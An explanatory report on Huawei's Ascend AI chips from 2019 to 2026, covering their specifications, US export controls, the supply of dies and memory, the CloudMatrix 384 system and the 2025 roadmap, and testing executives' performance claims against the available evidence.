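# Huawei's Ascend AI chips and what its leaders have claimed for them, 2019 to 2026

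## The Ascend 910 of 2019 and the US restrictions that followed

Ascend is the family of AI processors that Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and phones, designs for its own servers and cloud services. Huawei calls them neural processing units (NPUs). They are China's main domestic alternative to Nvidia's American chips. How powerful one chip is, how powerful a system of many chips is, and how many chips Huawei can make are separate questions. In 2019 the debate was almost entirely about the power of one chip.

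Many of the public claims for Ascend come from Eric Xu (Xu Zhijun). He joined Huawei in 1993 and ran its wireless network business, among other posts, before becoming deputy chairman and a rotating chairman, according to Huawei's biography *Mr. Xu Zhijun (Eric Xu)*. The rotating chairmen are a few senior executives who take six-month turns heading the board and its executive committee, and they keep the title between turns. Huawei's *Executives* page calls the one whose turn it is "the foremost leader of the company". Xu was a rotating chairman when he launched the Ascend 910 in August 2019, but his turn in charge began only that October, as Huawei's *Notice on Rotating Chairman Tenure* (2019) shows. He had another turn from April to September 2025. Wang Tao, a newcomer to the rotation, had his turn from April to September 2026, as Caixin's *Huawei Names Wang Tao Vice Chairman in Leadership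 Reshuffle* (2026) reported.

### How an AI chip works

In practice, a neural network is a very long list of numbers called weights. Running the network means multiplying an input by those weights and adding up the results, billions of times. An ordinary processor does a few of these calculations at once, while an AI chip has thousands of small multiply-and-add units working in step on a single piece of silicon called the logic die. One packaged chip may hold several dies, and companies do not all count chips the same way.

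The number of units that fit on a die depends on the process node, the generation of manufacturing. Nodes are named in nanometres, and a newer node (a smaller number) fits more transistors into the same area and uses less power for the same work. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that also makes Nvidia's chips, made the Ascend 910 for Huawei on a 7-nanometre process.

A large model's weights do not fit on the logic die, so they are stored beside it in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory dies with a very wide connection to the processor. If the memory cannot deliver data fast enough, the multiply-and-add units sit idle.

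A chip's speed and the number of weights its memory can hold both depend on the number format. FP16 uses 16 bits, or two bytes, for each number, FP8 uses 8 bits and FP4 uses 4. INT8 also uses 8 bits but holds only whole numbers. Halving the length makes numbers less precise, but it roughly doubles the operations a chip can do per second and lets the same memory hold twice as many weights. Manufacturers therefore quote several speeds for one chip, and comparing one chip's FP4 figure with another's FP16 figure overstates the first chip's relative speed about fourfold. The usual units are teraFLOPS (a trillion operations per second), PFLOPS (a thousand trillion) and EFLOPS (a million trillion).

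Training builds a model from data by repeatedly adjusting its weights, and for a large model it occupies many chips for weeks. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests, and for a chatbot it has two stages with different needs. In prefill, the chip processes all the words of the prompt together, so it uses each weight it fetches from memory in many multiplications, and the speed of its arithmetic limits how fast it can go. In decode, it produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and has to fetch the weights again for each token.

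A model of 10 billion weights in FP16 fills 20 gigabytes. A chip whose memory delivers one terabyte a second can read those weights 50 times a second, so a single user gets at most about 50 words a second, however fast the chip does arithmetic. Serving many users at once makes better use of each read, but memory speed still usually sets the limit. When a model is too big for one chip, the chips that share it must keep exchanging partial results, so the speed of the links between them also matters.

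### The launch of August 2019

Huawei announced the planned specifications of the Ascend 910 in 2018 and launched the finished chip in Shenzhen on 23 August 2019. At the launch, Xu said that "it has more computing power than any other AI processor in the world". Huawei (2019) gave its speed as 256 teraFLOPS in FP16 and 512 trillion operations per second in INT8. Huawei described the chip's maximum power draw of 310 watts, 11 per cent below the planned 350, as "much lower".

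The obvious rival was Nvidia's V100, a 2017 design that was still the leading chip for training. Nvidia rated it at 125 teraFLOPS in FP16 and 300 watts. Xu was right about the V100 on peak arithmetic, since the Ascend 910 offered about twice the operations per second for 3 per cent more power. Some of that advantage came from a newer manufacturing process, as TSMC made the V100 at 12 nanometres. The claim held against Nvidia for just under nine months, until Nvidia announced the 312-teraFLOPS A100 in May 2020.

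A peak figure is the speed a chip would reach if every unit were busy at every moment, which does not happen in real work. It leaves out memory speed, the links between chips, and the quality of the software that has to keep the units supplied. The Ascend 910's HBM delivered roughly 1.2 terabytes a second and the V100's 0.9, so the Ascend's advantage was about a third on work limited by memory speed. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductors and Artificial Intelligence*, a briefing for the US Congress, warns that companies may calculate operations per second differently.

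Huawei reported one test on a real workload, a typical training run of ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network. It said the Ascend 910 was about twice as fast as "other mainstream training cards". The 910's peak figure is twice the V100's, so the result is plausible. But Huawei did not name the rival cards. The Ascend also ran Huawei's own software, MindSpore, while the rivals ran Google's TensorFlow, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the chip. ResNet-50 is small, with about 25 million weights, so the result is weak evidence of how the 910 would perform on models that strain a chip's memory or need hundreds of chips together.

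MindSpore, which Huawei launched the same day, is a framework, the software developers use to describe and train models. Huawei said that a typical language-processing network took 20 per cent fewer lines of core code in MindSpore than in the leading frameworks, and Xu promised to make it open source in early 2020. MindSpore runs on CANN, the layer that turns a program's instructions into operations on an Ascend chip. Nvidia's counterpart to CANN, CUDA, had been available since 2007, and most AI code was written for it. CUDA's wide adoption was arguably harder to match than 125 teraFLOPS of computing speed, because a research group with working CUDA code had to rewrite or at least retest it before a faster Ascend chip was of any use.

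Xu told reporters that Huawei would sell Ascend processors only as part of its computing platforms, accelerator cards and cloud services (Tan, 2019, *Huawei steps up its AI game with the Ascend 910 AI processor*). Huawei gave no price but promised to be competitive with high-end rivals, and Nvidia's chips then cost up to $10,000 each. Tan read the decision not to sell the chips separately as Huawei positioning itself as a systems house rather than a supplier of components. Huawei's later claims fit that reading, since they are mostly about systems. The decision also meant that outsiders could test the 910 only as part of another Huawei product.

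### Losing TSMC

Huawei launched the chip while already under US sanctions. The Commerce Department had put the company on the Entity List, its list of organisations to which exports need a licence, on 16 May 2019. In the official notice, *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), the department's Bureau of Industry and Security cited a US indictment on 13 counts, including alleged breaches of sanctions on Iran, and said it would normally refuse licences. The listing also covered 68 affiliates, including HiSilicon, the Huawei subsidiary that designs its chips. The department added another 46 affiliates on 19 August, four days before the launch.

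When asked at the event what this meant for the future of the 910, Xu said, "We've already become used to living and working with entity list restrictions," and that he thought they were unlikely to end. He expected challenges and lost efficiency, but nothing insurmountable. In *Huawei Launches New A.I. Chip As Company Enters ‘Battle Mode’ To Survive*, Barrett (2019) reported these remarks alongside a memo to staff that week in which Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, wrote of a "live or die moment". Xu also confirmed that Synopsys and Cadence, the two American companies whose software HiSilicon used to design chips, could no longer work with Huawei, but said there would always be alternatives.

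He may have been right about design software, but manufacturing was the greater weakness, since HiSilicon had no factory. The 2019 listing had not stopped TSMC from supplying Huawei, because it applied only to goods that fell under US export rules, and chips made in Taiwan from a Chinese design generally did not. US officials regarded this as an evasion. The Department of Commerce complained in *Commerce Addresses Huawei’s Efforts to Undermine Entity List*, its announcement of the rule that took effect on 15 May 2020, that Huawei was commissioning its chips from "overseas foundries using U.S. equipment".

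The new rule required any plant in the world that used certain American chipmaking equipment, or equipment derived from certain American technology, to get a US licence before making a chip to Huawei's design and delivering it to Huawei. No advanced chipmaker could do without such equipment, so the rule covered TSMC, although officials did not name it. Chips already in production on 15 May could still go to Huawei if they shipped within 120 days, by mid-September. TSMC told investors in July that it had taken no new orders from Huawei since the rule came in and did not plan to ship anything to the company after the deadline.

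The May rule covered only chips that Huawei had designed, so Huawei could still buy chips designed by other companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020), in force from 17 August, removed that limit. It covered a foreign-made chip "no matter from whose design" if the plant that made it depended on American technology and either the chip was going into a Huawei product or Huawei was a party to the sale. The May rule threatened Ascend's logic die, and the wording of the August rule also covered parts that Huawei bought from other companies, such as memory. Officials also added 38 more Huawei affiliates to the Entity List, many of them Huawei Cloud companies. Huawei had said that cloud services were one of the ways it would offer Ascend to customers.

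Officials could still grant licences, and they said they would consider applications for telecoms equipment below the 5G standard case by case. All other applications faced a presumption of refusal. So about a year after Xu had presented the 910, Huawei had a competitive design but could no longer have TSMC manufacture it. It turned to SMIC, the leading Chinese manufacturer, whose processes were well behind TSMC's, although TSMC dies later turned up in Ascend chips.

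### Nvidia's best chips leave the Chinese market

Up to this point US policy had only harmed Ascend. Chinese internet companies could train models on Nvidia's A100, which was faster than the 910 and ran existing code, so they had little reason to consider Huawei's chips. That began to change on 26 August 2022, when the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the A100 and the forthcoming H100 in China, according to a company statement reported in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million*.

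A general rule aimed at China as a whole followed on 7 October. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), officials argued that advanced chips served China's military modernisation, weapons design and surveillance, and they set a presumption of refusal for most licence applications. A chip had to meet two thresholds to count as advanced. Its links to other chips had to run at 600 gigabytes per second or more, as the law firm Covington (2022) explained, and its trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the format, had to reach 4,800. The A100 comes to 312 times 16, or 4,992. The Ascend 910, launched three years before the rule as the "world's most powerful AI processor", comes to 4,096 and so would not have counted as advanced.

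The rule applied only to chips that exceeded both thresholds, so Nvidia could keep selling to China by making chips that fell below one of them. It released the A800 and later the H800, which were versions of the A100 and H100 with slower links between chips. Chinese buyers lost some performance in large clusters but very little on a single chip, so they still had little reason to buy Ascend chips instead.

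The same rule made Huawei's supply problem worse. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), exporting American equipment to plants in China that made logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below now required a licence, and Chinese-owned plants could expect a refusal. SMIC's plants were the obvious example. The rule also restricted the support Americans could give to production at plants making such chips.

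On 17 October 2023 the US government closed the gap that Nvidia had used. It dropped the test for link speed, kept the threshold for computing power, and added a limit on performance density (roughly, computing power per unit of die area). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) described this limit as a way "to preempt future workarounds". Nvidia (2023) told its shareholders that the rule covered the A100, A800, H100 and H800, and even the RTX 4090, a gaming card. The rule was due to take effect in mid-November, but on 23 October the government applied it to Nvidia's data-centre chips immediately. This cut off customers such as Tencent and ByteDance, according to TechNode's *US tells Nvidia to immediately cease AI chip exports to China* (2023), and press reports put the Chinese orders at risk at $5 billion.

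According to Rhodium Group's *All In* (2023), the message to chip designers was that they should not bother making special versions for China, because "the rules will catch up". Nvidia nevertheless began selling the H20 in 2024. Its peak of 148 teraFLOPS in FP16 kept it under the new limits and was well below what Huawei had claimed for the Ascend 910 in 2019, but its memory was more than three times as fast, which made it a good chip for decode. Chinese companies that wanted more computing power per chip for training than Nvidia could legally sell them now had a reason to consider Ascend, if Huawei could find a manufacturer for it.

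## The Ascend 910B, the 910C and CloudMatrix 384, 2023 to mid-2025

The Ascend 910B, Huawei's successor to the 910, first appeared in technical documents in October 2022, the same month as the first general US rule on AI chips for China. Huawei held no launch event for the chip and said little about it in public. Analysts at CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, pieced together its design from server manuals and other documentation.

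### The 910B and the A100

The fastest version of the 910B has a peak speed of 400 teraFLOPS in FP16 and 64 gigabytes of HBM with a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes a second. Nvidia's A100 reaches 312 teraFLOPS, and its larger version has 80 gigabytes of memory at about 2 terabytes a second. On paper, the fastest 910B was therefore quicker at arithmetic than the larger A100 but had less memory and lower bandwidth. Huawei also sold slower versions of the 910B, at 313 and 280 teraFLOPS. By then Nvidia had the H100, which reaches 989.5 teraFLOPS.

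The 910B's figure was 80 teraFLOPS higher than the 320 reached by the fastest version of Huawei's 2019 chip, but the real improvement was smaller. CSET traced 40 of the added teraFLOPS to a faster clock and 20 to an extra vector unit in each core. Vector units handle the simpler operations between matrix multiplications. Huawei had left them out of its 2019 figure, and including them in the 910B's added the last 20.

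The best-known comparison with the A100 came from Liu Qingfeng, founder and chairman of the Chinese AI company iFlytek, a Huawei customer. In August 2023 he told a business forum that the capability of Huawei's GPU was "already the same as that of Nvidia A100". According to Li's *iFlytek founder Liu Qingfeng* (2023), he also said Huawei had sent three of its co-chairmen to iFlytek to help. Asia Business Daily's *China's AI Counterattack* reported that the evidence was that training a very large model took about as long on Huawei's chip as on the A100. Liu did not name the chip, but iFlytek identified it as the 910B at a results briefing that October.

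In June 2024 Wang Tao, chief operating officer of a Huawei-linked innovation centre in Jiangsu province and a namesake of the later rotating chairman, told a semiconductor conference in Nanjing that there was "not much difference" between Ascend and Nvidia's A100. According to TMTPost's *Ascend AI Computing Power Outperforms Nvidia A100, Says Huawei Executive* (2024), he said Ascend's efficiency was 0.8 to 1.2 times the A100's on iFlytek's large cluster, and up to 1.1 times in training models such as Meta's Llama. Silicon UK's *Huawei Claims AI Chip Equals Nvidia* reports him as saying that the 910B delivered 80 per cent of the A100's performance in some language-model training tests and beat it by 20 per cent in others.

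Neither man gave the details needed to repeat the tests, such as model sizes or the number of chips, and both had an interest in Ascend's success. Still, Wang's range is believable. The fastest 910B has 1.28 times the A100's peak arithmetic speed, so a range of 0.8 to 1.2 implies that some of this theoretical advantage is lost in use, as one would expect with less mature software. Wang also conceded a shortfall in training language models, the job for which Chinese companies most wanted the A100. Nvidia seems to have taken the competition seriously, since Reuters reported in May 2024 that it had cut the price of its H20 to more than 10 per cent below the 910B's.

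### Two dies in one package

The 910C has two dies in one package. Engineers at Huawei and SiliconFlow, a company that runs AI models for customers, describe the chip in detail in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Each die performs 376 teraFLOPS in FP16, slightly less than the fastest 910B, so the 910C is faster only because it has two dies.

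| Chip | Peak FP16 (teraFLOPS) | Memory (GB) | Memory speed (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 80 | 2.0 |
| Ascend 910B, fastest version | 400 | 64 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 910C | 752 | 128 | 3.2 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989.5 | 80 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia Blackwell, as used in the GB200 | 2,500 | 192 | 8.0 |

The 910C has about three quarters of the H100's arithmetic throughput, nearly the same memory bandwidth and considerably more memory, which makes it relatively better suited to decode than to prefill or training. It uses two dies, while the H100 uses one. The link between the 910C's dies carries 270 gigabytes a second each way, not much more than the 196 that each die can exchange with the rest of the system. Huawei's engineers assign work to the dies separately, as if they were two smaller chips.

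The 910C also has no native support for FP8, which the H100 runs at twice its FP16 speed. It does support INT8, but INT8's values are evenly spaced, so if the scale is stretched to include a large outlier, many small numbers round to the same value. FP8's values are close together near zero and farther apart elsewhere, which suits neural networks because most of their numbers are small and a few are large.

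The lack of FP8 mattered because the Chinese company DeepSeek had designed its R1 model, released in January 2025, around that format. To run R1 on the 910C, Zuo and colleagues converted it to INT8. They multiplied the weights by a scaling factor and divided the inputs by the same factor, which leaves the exact product unchanged, and searched for the factor that gave the smallest error after rounding. They also redistributed outliers and clipped extreme values block by block. Over 16 benchmarks the converted model scored about the same as DeepSeek's own service. It scored 90.82 against 91.05 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 78.96 against 78.12 on problems from the AIME mathematics competition. So the lack of FP8 reduces accuracy only slightly when running a finished model. It is probably a bigger handicap in training, where the weights keep changing and engineers can't work out the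 best scaling in advance.

### Who made the parts

Many outsiders assumed that SMIC manufactured the 910B. CSET called the chip "a true Chinese-made alternative" to the A100 and took its smaller number of active cores (20 to 25, down from 30 to 32) as a sign that SMIC had poor yields or too little capacity.

Bloomberg's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) reported that the Canadian research firm TechInsights had taken apart an Ascend accelerator and found a 910B made by TSMC. TSMC replied that it had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020. Huawei said it had not produced chips via TSMC since the 2020 rule changes, and added, "Huawei has never launched the 910B chip." That was true only in the sense that there had been no launch event, since Baidu alone had ordered more than 1,000 of the chips in 2023.

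*Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives an explanation that would fit both denials. It says Huawei obtained about $500 million worth of 7-nanometre wafers through another company, Sophgo. It estimates that TSMC provided 2.9 million dies in this way, and says that every 910B and 910C acquired by TechInsights, the US government and others contained TSMC dies. SMIC could also make the dies but, according to the paper, had made only a small minority of them.

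The memory also came from abroad. Patel and colleagues named Samsung as the main supplier and estimated that Huawei had stockpiled 13 million HBM stacks before the US restricted their export to China at the end of 2024. They also said suppliers could get around the restriction because it covered only HBM sold on its own. A supplier could attach the memory to a cheap logic chip with weak solder and ship the package legally, and the Chinese buyer could then remove the memory.

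TechInsights confirmed the main points in October 2025, when it found TSMC dies and an older type of HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix in several samples of the 910C, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). TSMC said that the die was the same one TechInsights had analysed a year earlier, and that production and sales had stopped since then, Notebookcheck reported. The 910B and 910C are therefore good evidence that Huawei can design chips, but much weaker evidence that China can make them. The teardowns also undercut CSET's inference about SMIC's yields, at least for the chips that SMIC didn't make.

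### How CloudMatrix 384 works

CloudMatrix 384 links 384 of these chips so tightly that software can treat them as one machine. Huawei calls such a system a SuperPoD and sells this one's hardware as the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD.

Large models increasingly need such links. DeepSeek-R1 is a "mixture of experts" model with 671 billion weights. Each layer divides most of its weights among 256 small sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only eight of them, which greatly reduces the arithmetic. But if the experts are on different chips, every token has to travel to its eight experts and back at every layer, and slow links leave the chips idle much of the time.

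Zuo and colleagues write that each server, or node, in the system holds eight 910Cs, four of Huawei's Kunpeng general-purpose processors and seven switch chips, which route data. Four nodes fill a rack, and twelve racks hold all 384 Ascend chips. Four more racks contain only switches, for a total of 16 racks.

Each 910C can send 392 gigabytes a second to the others while receiving as much, so the eight in a node can send a total of 3,136. Each of the node's seven switch chips has 16 outgoing links of 28 gigabytes a second, which also comes to 3,136. Every chip can therefore send data out of its node at full speed without queuing. In tests, a die read data from another node at 164 gigabytes a second, compared with 167 within its own node. The delay for a small read rose from 1.2 to 1.9 millionths of a second, which matters little when large amounts of data are moving.

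Inside a node, the chips connect to the switches through the circuit board. Outside the node, the cables are optical, because at these speeds copper works only over a couple of metres. Patel and colleagues counted 6,912 optical transceivers, or 18 per chip. These devices turn electrical signals into light and back, and each one uses power and can fail. In 2022 Nvidia designed an optically linked system of 256 H100s but never put it into production, because it was too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. Nvidia's current system, the GB200 NVL72, packs 72 chips into one rack so that copper can connect them.

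### Against Nvidia's NVL72

Patel and colleagues put the total computing power of CloudMatrix 384 at 300 PFLOPS in BF16, a 16-bit format that runs at the same speed as FP16. Nvidia's NVL72 reaches about 180, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. Dividing each total by the number of chips gives:

- Huawei: 300 ÷ 384 = 0.78 PFLOPS per chip
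- Nvidia: 180 ÷ 72 = 2.5 PFLOPS per chip

The comparison is fair because both companies' packages hold two dies. One Ascend has a little under a third of the computing power of one Blackwell chip, but Huawei uses 5.3 times as many chips, so its system has about 1.7 times the total computing power. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* also put the gap between the two chips at about threefold, down from roughly tenfold between Chinese and Western chips in 2018.

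CloudMatrix 384 also has 3.6 times the NVL72's memory and 2.1 times its total memory speed, but it draws 4.1 times the power. heise's *Huawei competes against Nvidia with many chips* puts its power draw at about 560 kilowatts. The Huawei system uses about two and a half times as much power per unit of arithmetic, 1.9 times as much for the same memory speed, and 1.2 times as much for the same memory capacity.

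The comparison with Nvidia favors Huawei most in 16-bit arithmetic. Blackwell also supports FP4, in which an NVL72 reaches about 720 PFLOPS. The 910C's lowest-precision format is INT8, in which 384 chips reach roughly 580 peta-operations per second. For models that work well in four bits, Nvidia's single rack is therefore ahead even in total computing power.

Patel and colleagues concluded that Huawei was a generation behind in chips but arguably a generation ahead in linking them together. They did not think power consumption would hold it back, because China had added as much generating capacity since 2011 as the whole US grid, and they saw silicon as China's real constraint. Their argument answers the objection about electricity well, but it strengthens the objection that the design uses too many chips. A CloudMatrix 384 needs 768 dies to outperform 144 of Nvidia's, and dies are what Huawei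 is shortest of, so the system's value to China depends on how many Huawei can build.

### Running DeepSeek-R1

All of these are peak figures. The most detailed source for measured performance is the paper by Zuo and colleagues, who ran DeepSeek-R1 on 256 chips of a CloudMatrix 384, with 96 assigned to prefill and 160 to decode. The 160 decode chips have 320 dies, enough to hold one expert each: 256 ordinary experts, 32 copies of an expert that every token uses, and 32 spares to relieve the busiest experts.

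In prefill, each 910C processed 5,655 tokens a second. The figure of 6,688 in the paper's summary is a projection that assumes work is spread perfectly evenly over the experts. In decode, each chip produced 1,943 tokens a second while keeping every user's wait for the next token under 50 milliseconds. When the engineers tightened the limit to 15 milliseconds, output fell to 538 tokens a second because each chip could serve fewer users at once.

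The paper compares these results with published figures for Nvidia's older chips. SGLang, a widely used open-source program for running models, reached 6,288 tokens a second in prefill and 2,172 in decode on each H100. The 910C produced about 90 per cent of the H100's output in both stages, a strong result for a chip with three quarters of its arithmetic throughput. DeepSeek's own best measurements on the H800 were higher still, at 7,839 and 2,325.

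Huawei's claim to beat Nvidia rests on dividing output by peak arithmetic. In decode, that gives the 910C 1.29 tokens a second per teraFLOPS, against 1.10 for the H100. But memory speed usually limits decode, and the 910C's memory is almost as fast as the H100's. The 910C produces about 607 tokens a second for each terabyte per second of memory bandwidth, and the H100 about 648. The paper is good evidence that the 910C can run a leading model at close to the H100's speed, at least when Huawei's own engineers tune the software. It doesn't show that Ascend makes better use of its hardware than Nvidia does, and it includes no comparison with Blackwell.

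### Training, and the part played by CANN

Training is a harder test, because one chip that fails or falls behind can stall thousands of others. Huawei's main evidence that its chips can handle training comes from its own Pangu models. In *Pangu Ultra*, Huawei's Pangu Team (2025) describes training a model of 135 billion weights on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascend chips. Engineers judge such runs by utilisation, the share of the chips' peak arithmetic capacity used for calculations the model needs. The team reported utilisation of over 50 per cent, which is as good as large training runs on Nvidia's chips usually achieve.

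The team divided the model's layers among groups of chips, as on an assembly line. At first the chips spent 30 per cent of the time waiting for work from another group. The engineers cut this to 6.8 per cent by giving each group several smaller pieces of the model to alternate between.

Pangu Ultra is a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token and so gives the chips steady, predictable work, but mixture-of-experts models are harder to train. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes training one with 718 billion weights on about 6,000 Ascend chips. Utilisation was only about 30 per cent, even though Huawei had simulated how fast different designs would run on Ascend and chosen one of the fastest. The two reports establish that Huawei can train large models on Ascend, but with a considerable loss of efficiency on mixture-of-experts models, the type that DeepSeek builds.

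After DeepSeek released R1, Chinese authorities encouraged it to train the next model, R2, on Ascend chips, according to Olcott and Wu (2025) in the Financial Times report *Upcoming DeepSeek AI model failed to train using Huawei’s chips*. Huawei sent a team of engineers to DeepSeek's office, but DeepSeek never completed a successful training run on the chips. It went back to Nvidia for training and kept working with Huawei on inference. One person familiar with the matter said these problems were the main reason R2 missed its planned launch in May 2025, while another also mentioned slow data labelling. The report relies on unnamed sources, and neither company commented.

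One possible cause is CANN, Huawei's counterpart to CUDA. It consists of a driver, a runtime that schedules the work, and libraries of operators, which are ready-made routines for steps such as matrix multiplication. An adapter lets developers keep their code in PyTorch, the most popular AI framework. Zuo and colleagues describe moving existing work to Ascend as "almost friction-free". That may be true of a standard model whose operators Huawei has already optimised, but a laboratory that invents new methods needs new operators, which someone has to write and debug for Ascend. Huawei's own teams wrote special operators to get the results above.

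It is still uncertain how much CANN contributed to the R2 failure. Olcott and Wu do not name it, but they cite industry insiders who complained that Chinese hardware in general had unstable chips, slow links and inferior software. The lack of FP8 support may also have contributed, since DeepSeek had used that format to train its previous models. Ritwik Gupta, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who follows Ascend, spoke of "growing pains" and expected Huawei to overcome them in time.

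### Ren Zhengfei's interview of June 2025

Two months before that report, on 10 June 2025, the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, printed a front-page interview with Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei. Schneider (2025) translated it with comments in *Huawei Founder on US v China and Basic Research*. The interviewers asked about a recent warning from US officials that companies anywhere could break export rules by using Ascend chips. Ren said that the US had exaggerated Huawei's achievements and that the company still had to work to live up to that assessment. "Our single chips are still one generation behind the US," he said.

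He then gave three ways to make up for it. Mathematics would compensate for physics, meaning that better algorithms could get more out of slower silicon, as the conversion of R1 to INT8 did. "Non-Moore's" methods would compensate for Moore's law, the steady shrinking of transistors that Huawei could no longer count on. And clusters of chips would compensate for the weakness of each one. Later in the interview he went further, saying that "with stacking and clustering, our computing outcomes match the state of the art". He named China's plentiful electricity and advanced networks as advantages in AI. He was not worried about software, because he thought no foreign power could block what was ultimately mathematics and code. He thought the real bottleneck was education and the supply of talent, and said that a third of Huawei's annual research budget of 180 billion yuan went to basic research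 with no performance targets.

Schneider noticed that Ren was modest about the chips in one answer and dismissed any worry about them in another. He also thought Huawei and the Chinese government had good reason to play down their progress, so that Washington would see less need to enforce its controls. Semafor's *Huawei chips ‘one generation behind’ US, CEO says* (2025) took the admission more at face value and linked it to a report in The Information that Ascend chips regularly overheated.

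If anything, Ren's "one generation" understated how far Huawei's chips were behind. The H100 belongs to the generation before Blackwell, and the 910C is slower at arithmetic than the H100 even though it has two dies and the H100 has one. Each Huawei die delivers 376 teraFLOPS, which is much closer to the A100 of 2020 than to the H100. Ren's claim about clusters was better supported, provided "computing outcomes" means total 16-bit arithmetic or the ability to serve a model like R1. For training, the best evidence for his claim was Huawei's own Pangu models.

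## The roadmap of September 2025 and its acceleration in 2026

On 18 September 2025, three months after Ren's interview, Eric Xu gave dates and specifications for Huawei's next four AI chips at Huawei Connect, the company's annual conference in Shanghai. This was unusually open, since outsiders had had to work out the 910B's design from server manuals. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reveals long-range Ascend chip roadmap* (2025) called the roadmap the company's first official long-range strategy for Ascend.

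The plan started from Xu's (2025) admission in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* that Chinese chipmakers would stay behind the leading manufacturing processes "for a relatively long time", a point he had also made in a speech the year before. He concluded that China could rely only on the nodes it has, and that Huawei should get its gains by connecting more chips. Ren had said much the same about clusters in June, but Xu gave figures that outsiders could check.

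### Four chips in three years

| Chip | Planned date | FP8 (PFLOPS) | FP4 (PFLOPS) | Memory | Links to other chips (TB/s, both directions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Q1 2026 | 1 | 2 | 128 GB at 1.6 TB/s | 2 |
| Ascend 950DT | Q4 2026 | 1 | 2 | 144 GB at 4 TB/s | 2 |
| Ascend 960 | Q4 2027 | 2 | 4 | 288 GB at twice the 950DT's speed | 2.2 |
| Ascend 970 | Q4 2028 | 4 | 8 | 14.4 TB/s, capacity not given | 4 |

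Both versions of the 950 use the same logic dies but different memory. Slow memory slows prefill only a little, but decode and training need fast memory. Huawei therefore gives the 950PR a cheap in-house memory called HiBL 1.0, and the 950DT a faster one called HiZQ 2.0. Xu presented this as a saving for customers, who would not have to pay for speed they didn't need.

Epoch AI thinks the shortage of HBM explains the split. Xu called both memories HBM, but Epoch AI believes the 950PR probably uses something closer to the low-power memory in phones. A purported picture of the chip shows the memory too far from the logic dies for HBM, and the 910C's memory is twice as fast at the same capacity. That would let Huawei save its scarce HBM for the 950DT. The two explanations are compatible, since it makes sense to economise on HBM in a chip for prefill.

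The dies are also smaller. Epoch AI puts them at about 400 square millimetres each, compared with about 665 for the 910C's, and gives yield as the likely reason. TSMC made many of the 910C's dies, but for the 950 Huawei depends much more on SMIC. Because defects are scattered across a wafer, the share of dies without one falls exponentially as the dies get larger. Epoch AI illustrates this with a defect rate at which 70 per cent of 137-square-millimetre phone chips work. At that rate, about 18 per cent of 665-square-millimetre dies would work, and about 35 per cent of 400-square-millimetre ones. More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, so Huawei would get over three times as many working dies from each wafer.

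The 950 is probably weaker in 16-bit arithmetic than the 910C, the chip it replaces. Xu gave no 16-bit figure for it, but at the usual half of its FP8 speed it would reach about 500 teraFLOPS, a third less than the 910C's 752. But the 950 supports FP8 and FP4, which the 910C does not, so developers should no longer have to convert a model like DeepSeek-R1 to INT8. It also supports HiF8, Huawei's own 8-bit format, which Xu said comes close to FP16 in precision.

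Huawei also used some of the smaller die to make the chip easier to program. Earlier Ascend chips applied each instruction to a whole block of numbers, which is efficient but awkward when the data are scattered around memory. The 950 can also run many small threads that each handle their own data. CUDA works this way, so code written for Nvidia's chips should be easier to adapt.

The 950 still computes more slowly than Nvidia's chips. In FP8, the 950DT has about half the speed of the H100, which began shipping in 2022, although its memory is slightly faster. Nvidia's B300 reaches 13.5 PFLOPS in FP4, nearly seven times as fast as the 950.

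### Testing the claim for the Atlas 950

Xu made his boldest claims about systems. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due in the fourth quarter of 2026, would link up to 8,192 Ascend 950DT chips in 160 cabinets covering 1,000 square metres. It would deliver 8 EFLOPS in FP8 and 16 EFLOPS in FP4. The Atlas 960 SuperPoD would follow a year later with up to 15,488 chips and 30 EFLOPS in FP8. Xu said he was "pretty confident" that the Atlas 950 would remain the world's most powerful SuperPoD for the next few years.

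He compared it with the NVL144, the rack that Nvidia planned for the second half of 2026. Huawei's system would have 56.8 times as many processors and 6.7 times the computing power. Dividing one figure by the other shows how much each Ascend contributes. Nvidia was counting dies when it named the NVL144, which holds 72 packages of two dies each, and in 2026 it went back to counting packages and renamed the system NVL72. Xu counted each Ascend as one processor although it also has two logic dies, so the fairer comparison is with Nvidia's packages:

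- against one Nvidia die: 6.7 ÷ 56.8 = 0.12, or 12 per cent
- against one Nvidia package: 6.7 ÷ (8,192 ÷ 72) = 0.06, or 6 per cent

One Nvidia package has the computing power of about 17 Ascend chips, and seven Nvidia racks would have more than Huawei's 160 cabinets. Xu's ratio of 6.7 compares all 160 cabinets with a single Nvidia rack, and it matters only if the 8,192 Ascend chips can work as one machine.

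Google also competed with Huawei. It links up to 9,216 of its own Ironwood chips in one system, which it rates at 42.5 EFLOPS in FP8, more than five times the Atlas 950's figure. Google announced that system in April 2025, five months before Xu spoke, so his claim was already wrong on computing power alone, although Google connects its chips differently, in a three-dimensional grid.

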